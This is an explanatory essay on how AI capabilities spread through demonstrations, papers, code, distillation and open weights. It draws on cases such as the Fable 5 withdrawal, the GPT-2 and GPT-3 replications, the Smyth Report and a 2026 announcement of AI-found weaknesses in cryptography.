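# How AI techniques spread beyond recall: publication, replication and distillation

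## What can spread in AI, and what can still be withdrawn

In writing about artificial intelligence, diffusion means the spread of a capability from the developer who first achieved it to others, who can then use or rebuild it. A capability spreads through news that something works, published papers and code, a model's answers, and model files that anyone can download. The developer can later close some of these channels but not others.

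In June 2026 the American company Anthropic withdrew two language models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launching them. A US government order, which reached the company on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day. It could do this because customers had no copies of the models and could use them only through an API, an interface through which their programs send requests to a model and get answers back. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter, which blocks the reported way around the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. Switching the models off and on was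 easier than settling the political dispute, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

In April 2024 Microsoft put a model called WizardLM 2 online for anyone to download, then deleted the files a few hours later because its researchers had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had saved copies, which Microsoft could not delete. They posted them again on GitHub and Hugging Face, two public sites for sharing code and models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

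The difference matters because developers improve AI systems largely by releasing them, watching how they fail and correcting them. This approach assumes that corrections can still reach what developers have released.

### How developers make a language model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets the weights in stages.

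Pre-training costs the most. The developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model that has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. It only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

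In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour it wants, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces its own answers, people or a program score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring can be automatic in mathematics and coding, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code runs. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, get much of their skill from this kind of training. Developers also use these later stages for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

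Few developers publish figures for a whole training run, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made a model with 32 billion weights. Pre-training took about 47 days, including two short runs on selected material at the end, and used about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. It ran on 1,024 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, for most of that time. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took another nine days, partly because the team repeated stages with different settings to see which worked. At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days come to $2.75 million. That sum excludes the earlier research, in which the team worked out its method on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. Leading commercial models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according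 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts.

Training an AI model takes data, code and compute (processing power) and produces weights. Data, code and weights are files, which cost almost nothing to copy. Compute consists of chips, buildings and electricity, which nobody can copy. At two bytes per weight, eight weeks of training on a thousand chips can produce a file of about 64 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Whoever copies that file gets the benefit of the training without paying for it.

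### From the bare fact to the weights

The least that can spread is the knowledge that something works. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model that the company had not released solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. A demonstration like this provides public evidence of what an AI system can do but does not reveal the method. Rivals learned that the goal was achievable and worth funding, but they still had to work out how to reach it. Some developers withhold even this much. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places systems whose existence is known only to a small group at the closed end of its scale of release.

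An outline of the method is much more useful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training steps in order. The team first trained the model on thousands of worked problems written in a conversational, human-like style. It then applied reinforcement learning, had the model generate answers, and fine-tuned it on the good ones together with ordinary non-reasoning material. A second round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. The paper explains that the team added the starting examples because an earlier version, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. A reader with only this outline knows what to try, in what order, and one problem to avoid, but lacks the training examples, the code, the exact settings, and the tacit knowledge that people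 pick up by doing the work and never write down.

The full recipe fills most of those gaps. Solaiman's list of what helps others replicate a model includes the technical paper, the training code, settings such as the batch size, and the measurements logged during training. The Allen Institute published all of these for Olmo 3, along with the data and snapshots of the weights from every stage. With them, an outsider can rebuild the model, change its training at any point, or trace a piece of its reasoning back to the text it learned from. The outsider still needs the thousand chips and some judgement. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory behind the later stages of training, reinforcement learning above all, is underdeveloped, so the team has to find the best settings for each new base model by experiment. A recipe that works on one model is therefore only a good first guess for another.

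A model's abilities can spread through its outputs, without any explanation of how it acquired them. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", which can be a model that outsiders reach only through an API. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The student's developer needs a reasonable base model to begin with. Because distillation requires an existing teacher, it helps developers who are behind catch up but cannot directly push the best models further.

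Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it, study it, train it further and pass it on without anyone monitoring them. Running it may take powerful hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open flagship of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the file is about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed, far too large for a single consumer graphics card. *Beyond Release* (2025) draws a general distinction between what is available and what people can actually use. For a company or government that can rent servers, the difference comes down to the rental cost.

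Having one of these layers does not mean having the others. Someone with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can use a very strong model immediately but could not rebuild it. The complete Olmo recipe would let someone without chips understand a weaker model thoroughly, but they could not run it without its weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes open weights as only the final artifacts of a recipe. That is a fair complaint for anyone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but for most other purposes, good and bad, people want the weights.

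### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model's weights stay with its developer, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, kept that term for releases that include the training data and code. By that definition, Olmo is open source and Alibaba's Qwen is only open-weight.

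The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from systems closed to outsiders, through chat applications and APIs, to weights, data and code without restrictions on use. The only boundary that matters for withdrawal is the point at which the weights can be downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) marks the same point in red on its own scale.

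A correction to a closed model reaches everyone at once, as Anthropic's filter did. For this reason, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) includes the measure of first offering a model to a few selected users through a hosted API, while the developer can still update or shut down every instance. With an open model, each holder has to install the correction, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that there is no guarantee they will. Developers of open models therefore have to make corrections before release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, posted the weights in early November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had reduced the hacking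 material in the training data before releasing the weights.

A licence gives the developer some control over a model, at least on paper. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and Google's terms for its first Gemma models allowed it to restrict their use remotely. Lambert pointed out that courts have tested little of this. The terms are also unlikely to deter someone who has already decided to misuse a model.

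Many users value open weights because they cannot be withdrawn. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, for reasons unrelated to the business, while one that runs open weights on its own machines cannot lose them that way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this dependability as a benefit of open weights, along with privacy and certain kinds of safety research, but also describes the risk of misuse as irreversible.

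A closed model stays closed only while its developer keeps the weights safe. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a version on its own servers, but someone leaked the weights twelve days into the release. As of December 2025, no theft of weights from a leading laboratory had been publicly confirmed, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* casts doubt on whether current data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

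### Three senses of "irreversible"

People who call a step in AI irreversible may mean any of three things, and a step can be irreversible in one sense but not in another.

They may mean that nobody can recall the copies, as with WizardLM 2. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone determined will find a saved copy. The same holds for datasets, papers and a model's answers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers kept the answers they had already received.

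Irreversibility may also mean that nobody can make people forget. If every copy of a model were deleted, its engineers would still know how they built it, and their rivals would still know that it can be done. This kind of irreversibility applies to demonstrations and published methods, where there may be no file worth recalling. It also limits what withdrawing a product achieves. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic tested other models on the software flaws described in the report behind the government's order, which Fable 5 had found. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious stake in that result, but if it is right, the order took one model off the market while others could still find those flaws.

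The remaining sense is whether a society can offset the consequences by adapting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this capacity resilience and divides it into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting so that the next one does less harm. If a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, and its weights are beyond recall and its recipe is widely known, its release still does limited damage when software owners have patched the holes and keep offline backups. AISI therefore treats the months in which only closed models have such a skill as time for defenders to prepare. Help with building a biological weapon is a much worse case. Laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA and governments can stockpile vaccines, and both would reduce the toll of an attack, but no later adaptation can bring back the people it killed. How well such measures would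 work is largely a guess for now, because the report's examples come from disasters in which AI played no part.

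## What rivals learn from knowing that something works

How much a rival gains from a bare demonstration, such as OpenAI's Olympiad result, depends mostly on how far the rival had been held back by doubt that it could be done, rather than by the difficulty of doing it.

### The decision to try

In a hypothetical example, a company could spend $50 million attempting a new capability that would be worth $300 million if the attempt succeeded and nothing if it failed. Its engineers estimate a 10% chance of success, so the expected return is 0.10 × 300 = $30 million, which is $20 million less than the cost, and the company doesn't try. Then a competitor shows a working system, and the engineers raise their estimate to 40%. The expected return is now 0.40 × 300 = $120 million, which is $70 million more than the cost. The attempt has become worth making even though the cost and payoff haven't changed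 and nobody has told the company how the competitor did it.

The jump from 10% to 40% makes sense if the original estimate combined two separate doubts. The engineers may have thought there was a 25% chance that anyone could do it with current techniques, and a 40% chance that their own team would succeed if it was possible. Multiplying the two gives 10%. A demonstration by a rival removes the doubt about feasibility but not the doubt about the team, whose chance cannot rise above 40% until it learns something more.

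An attempt that costs $50 million and would earn $300 million if it succeeded breaks even at a one-in-six chance. A demonstration changes a company's decision only if it raises the company's estimate above that. A company that already put its chance at 30% would have made the attempt anyway, and one whose estimate rises from 1% to 10% still won't. The demonstration can also shrink the prize, because whoever succeeded first may take most of the customers. At a 40% chance, the attempt loses money on average once the prize falls below $125 million.

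Demonstrations also matter to teams that have already started. Suppose a team has ten candidate methods and believes there is a 25% chance that one of them works, with each equally likely to be the one. It tries five, and all fail. The chance that any of the remaining five works falls to about 14%, and the next try has just under a 3% chance. A sensible manager would think about stopping. If a rival then shows a working system, and the team is sure that the rival's method is on its list, the five failures have narrowed the search to the other five methods, and the next try has a 20% chance.

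### Shortening the search

If a team knows that one of its ten methods works, and each is equally likely to be the one, testing them one by one takes an average of (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 tries. A hint that cuts the list to three lowers the average to (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2. At a hypothetical $5 million a try, the hint saves an average of $17.5 million.

In a real search, an experienced team tries the likeliest methods first, so a hint saves it less than this. But a team can rarely tell whether a machine learning experiment failed because of a wrong idea, a mistake in the code or bad settings. If it knows the idea works, it will keep looking for the mistake when it might otherwise have dropped the idea.

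Demonstrations usually come with hints, even if the developer doesn't intend to give any. Outsiders can see how long a system takes, what it costs and what kinds of mistakes it makes. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways true information can lead to harm, and three of his types apply here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details, and Bostrom includes the mere demonstration that something is possible in this type. An attention hazard comes from pointing to one option among many that were already public. Attackers have to search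 through countless ways of doing harm, so a warning that dwells on one of them shortens the search.

In the invented example, the company got the idea when its competitor showed a working system, and the hint drew its attention to three of the ten methods. With the data, it would not have needed to search at all. Bostrom also warned that clumsy concealment can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that there is something worth finding.

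### Silence, the Smyth Report and the spies

In 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), a blog post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, suggests that this was arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead. The secrecy concealed details but gave away what Bellovin calls "the high-order bit", the most significant digit of a number, which in this case was that the subject was promising enough to pursue in the middle of a war.

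Flyorov could draw that conclusion from the silence only because the physicists had been publishing freely until then. He had also worked on fission himself and knew whose papers to look for. By the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies had passed Moscow a British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible, so it is hard to tell how much his letter added.

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 removed any remaining doubt that an atomic bomb was feasible. Five days later the US government published a long official account of the bomb project, which became known as the Smyth Report. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a historical study, gives several reasons for this surprising openness. One was a belief that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a matter, and another was a feeling that the Soviets would easily get most of the information anyway. An official account would also draw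 a clear line between what people could and could not discuss, at a time when journalists were investigating and tens of thousands of former employees might talk.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and cared a great deal about security, allowed the report to be published. His critics in the government thought it gave away far too much. Both sides wanted to slow the Soviets' work on a bomb, but they disagreed about what would help a rival most. Groves guarded the most advanced technical secrets. The critics thought the general outline would save the Soviets more time, since it showed which routes the Americans had taken and on what scale.

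The historian Michael Gordin, whom the study quotes, sides mostly with the critics. Soviet managers used the report as a guide to methods of separating isotopes (the hard step in making bomb fuel from uranium), a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the work. Even its omissions were informative, because a method the report left out had probably failed.

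The Soviet atomic bomb is a poor test of how much rivals learn just from knowing that something works, because the Soviets also had spies. These spies carried about 10,000 pages of technical material out of the American project, and two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test in 1949. Having two sources mattered a good deal because it reassured the Soviets that the FBI had not planted a fake, and the leaders of their project had reason to think they would be shot if the test failed.

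The stolen design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, most of which the Western Allies had bought up. The shortage made the uranium bomb, the simpler kind used on Hiroshima, slow and expensive for the Soviets to build, but they could make plutonium from the poor ore they had. So Groves was right that technical details were worth guarding, even though he underrated the outline. The four years between Hiroshima and the Soviet test show how fast a determined state moved with the demonstration, the outline and a large part of the details. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped the Soviets up but that they could have built a bomb within a few years without it. That conclusion depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the spying, and even 10,000 pages could not contain all the know-how of the people who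 wrote them.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is an example from biology that involved no spies. The program, made by Google's British laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In November 2020 it won CASP, a contest to predict shapes known to the organisers but not the entrants, by a margin that surprised the field. DeepMind did not publish its paper or code until July 2021.

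Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's announcement, a small academic team at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, a program that came close to matching it, despite limited public information. Epoch AI counts this as evidence for what it calls "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too.

DeepMind had given a talk and published a short abstract outlining its main design choices, including a network built around attention, a technique that lets a program weigh each part of its input against every other part. The Washington group therefore had an outline of the method as well as a demonstration that it worked. The group was also about as well prepared as any rival could be. Its laboratory had worked on protein structure for decades and had come second in the same contest, so it already considered the problem worth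 attempting. AlphaFold 2 changed which methods the group tried. The seven months are best read as the time an expert team with a good outline needs to come close, and a team starting from scratch would have needed longer.

### Two laboratories and a secret about encryption

The people behind a December 2026 demonstration in public-key cryptography tried hard to give away as little as possible. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key while others listen in, and most secure connections on the internet begin this way. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knew, impractical to reverse. RSA, which dates from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of breaking a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses much shorter keys. Engineers have been replacing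 both with newer "post-quantum" methods because a large enough quantum computer, which does not yet exist, could break the old ones.

On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the companies. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies say these do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. The weaknesses are also unrelated to a theoretical attack that Anthropic published in full on 30 November, which targets one family of post-quantum methods.

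The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also did not disclose what an attack would cost or whether they had both found the same weakness. Access to the findings is restricted, and both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

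In a joint statement, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". But in its own press release that day, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA described the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately.

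The joint statement and the NSA's release can both be true. The joint statement concerns only the AI discoveries, while the NSA's release adds the danger from quantum computers and is aimed at people who guard secrets for decades. An adversary can record their encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The joint statement also denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), a cryptography engineer's reading from the same day, suggests that the attack may be barely practical, so few organisations could afford to run it for now. British officials, whom Tsai also quotes, spoke of "no immediate threat", and the companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which leaves open a threat to somebody in particular.

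### Reading between the lines

Within a few hours, Valsorda had inferred a probable target from this careful wording. He reasoned that a method for quantum computers would not be a significant threat without some progress in building those computers, and the agencies mentioned none, so the attack probably runs on ordinary machines. The NSA's technical guidance also tells operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems. The list includes every elliptic curve except two of the larger ones, and leaves out RSA. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had also accepted a stopgap it previously advised against, a mix of old and new methods, which he took as a sign of haste.

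Others read the same guidance more cautiously. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that it does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. On that reading, the list could simply repeat standing policy. Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), accepts Valsorda's reading and infers that, since RSA is still acceptable, the AI systems have probably made no progress on factoring, or perhaps have proved that it is inherently hard. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, named both RSA and elliptic curves when he urged people to move. He may have been speaking loosely, or allowing for future attacks.

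Whichever reading is right, a rival laboratory learned a lot without doing the work itself. It knows that a current AI model can find serious weaknesses in deployed cryptography. It also has a plausible guess about where to point its own model, and a fair idea that no quantum computer is needed. In Bostrom's terms, the companies held back the data, but the announcement released the idea and the guidance drew attention to a short list. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because millions of system owners have to replace their cryptography and will not do so unless they are told to hurry.

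Rivals can learn from what a lab does as well as from what it says. A presidential order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, while Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years out to the first half of 2027. Anthropic had also published its theoretical attack in full because nobody could use it in practice, so the decision to withhold the other findings suggests that somebody could use those.

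### What two discoveries imply about secrecy

The most informative part of the companies' statement may be that they found weaknesses "separately". If only one laboratory had found a weakness, that could have been luck or unusual insight, and the laboratory might have kept it secret for years. Two laboratories finding weaknesses within months of each other suggests that models of this strength tend to find them when asked.

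A rough calculation shows how much others' successes should change a laboratory's estimate of its own chances. Suppose every laboratory with a strong enough model has the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the next laboratory's chance at (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s successes in n tries. That is one in two before anyone has tried, and three in four after two successes in two tries. The calculation has to count every try, but laboratories seldom announce failures. If four others had also tried and failed, the next laboratory's chance would be three in eight.

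The two companies are not perfectly independent either. They hire from the same pool of people and train their models in similar ways, so a laboratory that works differently might do worse than these figures suggest. If both companies found the same weakness, a third laboratory will probably find it too. If they found different ones, there are probably more to find, and keeping these two secret protects less of the internet than it appears to.

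Secrecy still helps against anyone who lacks a model as strong as the unreleased ones, until they get one. In December 2026, nearly everyone lacked such a model. The companies did not count on secrecy working longer than that. They noted that American laboratories are not the only ones, and argued for replacing the vulnerable methods soon.

Researchers can rediscover a secret technique without any demonstration or hint that it works. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out the idea of public-key cryptography in secret by 1970. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of his work, published the idea about six years later, in 1976.

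In about 1990 Bellovin invented an attack on the system that translates internet names into addresses, and chose not to publish it. He showed the paper only to trusted colleagues and to a team that coordinates responses to security problems. Attackers used it anyway, whether through a leak, a theft or rediscovery. He decided he had been wrong to withhold it, because the delay had mainly held up countermeasures. Defenders against quantum attacks are in a better position in 2026, because post-quantum standards have existed since 2024 and system owners can adopt them without knowing how an attack works.

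Goldwasser (2026) supports care in publishing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is a Turing Award winner and a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. The two laboratories cited her argument in their statement.

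The US government seems to have wanted more than careful publishing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Axios reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, and Reuters confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results, and a pause does limit how much there is to steal. But a rival who hears that three leading laboratories have stopped work on one subject at the government's request is in much the same position as Flyorov in the library, except that the rival can read about the halt in the news.

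### Rivals who were coming anyway

When a rival matches a breakthrough soon after it is demonstrated, the demonstration may have prompted the work, or the rival may have been nearly there already, so it is easy to give demonstrations too much credit. Close competitors read the same papers and buy the same chips, so they tend to reach the same results at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, each found weaknesses in cryptography without a public demonstration by the other.

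The story behind the "four-minute mile" effect is weaker than its reputation. In the popular version, Roger Bannister broke a mental barrier on 6 May 1954 by running a mile in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds, and runners everywhere then ran under four minutes. The Australian John Landy did beat Bannister's time 46 days later, but he had been running miles in about 4:02 since December 1952 and had already planned a season in Finland, where the tracks were faster and the competition stronger. When Landy broke four minutes, Chris Chataway, who had set the pace for Bannister in May, was chasing him.

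The barrier had also stood for ordinary reasons. The Swede Gunder Hägg ran 4:01.4 in 1945, but athletics officials then banned him and his main rival for taking money. For more than a year after Bannister's run, Landy was the only other person to run a mile in under four minutes.

Some demonstrations have taken a long time to match. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training method. Rivals could use the model and see what it did, but they still had to gather the chips and data and learn to train at that scale. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became the first model from another company to displace it from the top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if AI improves mainly because developers make their models bigger, stolen ideas about algorithms help a rival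 little. The same should hold for ideas that a rival picks up by watching.

Epoch AI doubts on similar grounds that copying can close the gap between the laboratories with the most computing power and those with perhaps a tenth as much. Even a company that immediately knew how to reproduce a new model would need about three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out for themselves what works, despite other people's results. Leading laboratories can also copy from their smaller rivals, whose publications they read. Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited, and it does not dispute that others followed o1 within months.

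Sometimes nobody repeats an achievement, even though everyone knows it is possible, because being second is worth much less than being first. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, on live television. The Soviet Union, which had been trying to do the same, gave up its programme in the 1970s, and more than half a century after the landing no other country had sent people there.

Knowing that something is possible does not give a rival the ability to do it. In the early 1950s the American runner Wes Santee was trying, like Roger Bannister and John Landy, to run a mile in under four minutes. Santee learned that it was possible when Bannister did it in May 1954, but his own best time, set the following year, was 4:00.5.

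## What papers and code give away, and attempts to hold them back

A rival learns much more from a published paper than from a demonstration, though seldom enough to repeat the result at the first attempt.

### What a paper includes and omits

A typical paper about a language model gives the model's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers), its objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and its headline results on public tests. Many also list settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Few come with the training data or code, and hardly any describe failed training runs.

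In 2022, during a fellowship at the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated how much these omissions hinder people who try to rebuild a model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of his findings, covers GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and eight similar models. The figures are best guesses with wide ranges. Cottier thinks a replicator saves about 8% of the total computing cost, or anywhere from 1% to 20%, when a developer publishes all its settings. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, borrowed GPT-3's settings for a smaller model and finished about a month sooner. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta's better-staffed laboratory by perhaps two weeks. EleutherAI lost another four weeks or so because nobody had published a large enough dataset or the code for making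 one.

Failed runs are probably the most expensive thing papers leave out. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run and about $49 million on the whole project, including experiments and false starts. Meta's researchers had the GPT-3 paper when they set out to copy the model, but they still spent about $6 million in all, including $1.7 million for the final run. Reading about OpenAI's failures would not have saved them the entire difference, since some problems come from a team's own machines. Meta did publish a logbook of its training, during which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts.

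A single published idea can be more useful than all of a model's training settings. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, because each token requires roughly two operations per weight to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By their formula, a model with only 15 billion weights would match GPT-3 if it trained on about 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who read the paper could cut the computing needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by two-thirds.

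### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million-weight version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Meanwhile, four academic partners studied how people might misuse GPT-2 and how to detect its writing.

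Others rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs in August, more than two months before the full release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who interviewed one of the pair, report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious person could do the same. OpenAI conceded much of the point. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, because motivated people could rebuild the rest.

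OpenAI's staff watched public forums for signs of misuse and found a handful of explicit plans but no large-scale abuse. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill, and OpenAI suspected that press coverage of its announcement had drawn them in. The company could not see what governments or organised criminals were doing. Its evidence also does not show whether the nine months gave people time to prepare or the model was never very dangerous.

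### Rebuilding GPT-3

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper describing the model's architecture and settings, but kept the weights and offered access through an API. Seven months after the paper, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, 23 months after the paper. Its model, OPT-175B, scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests.

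Cottier attributes the gap between seven months and 23 months to what each laboratory lacked. DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and needed only to learn how useful such a model would be. For most others the main obstacle was computing power, then a shortage of people who had trained large models before. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Cottier was 85% confident that for two years only AI companies with more than $10 million, or partnerships that included one, had built anything comparable.

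Copying became easier over time. Meta's final run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's, largely because it used newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. Free software for spreading training over many chips had also improved. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which each published dataset, tool or small model makes the next large one easier to build. Even so, he thinks publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up copying more than the free software or donated computing time did.

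Short delays in publishing seem to have worked. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, and he believes both delays slowed other developers significantly. He also guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers, others would have taken about six months to make the same discoveries, with a range of one to 18 months. These are one person's judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and they are based on a single kind of model.

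### Who gains from a publication

OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw and wait for a fix before making it public. Its critics also drew on that field, arguing that attackers would find out anyway and that defenders needed to know. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these practices could be applied to AI without examination, and worked out what they depend on.

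Publication helps attackers most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. It doesn't help attackers who cannot use the knowledge, or who would have discovered it themselves or heard it from each other anyway. Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a method. Five could discover it alone, 15 could rebuild the model from a paper, 30 would need the code as well, and 50 could do nothing without finished weights. A paper then helps 15 groups, a paper with code helps 45, and publishing everything helps 95. So researchers face separate decisions about releasing ideas, code, data and weights, and each affects a different set of people.

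Defenders gain from disclosure only if they did not already know about the danger and can afford to spread a remedy. Disclosing a software flaw tends to help them, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the system, one building at a time. Drawings of a uranium centrifuge help defenders even less. In the 1960s they would have helped India or Pakistan build a bomb, but not a better shelter.

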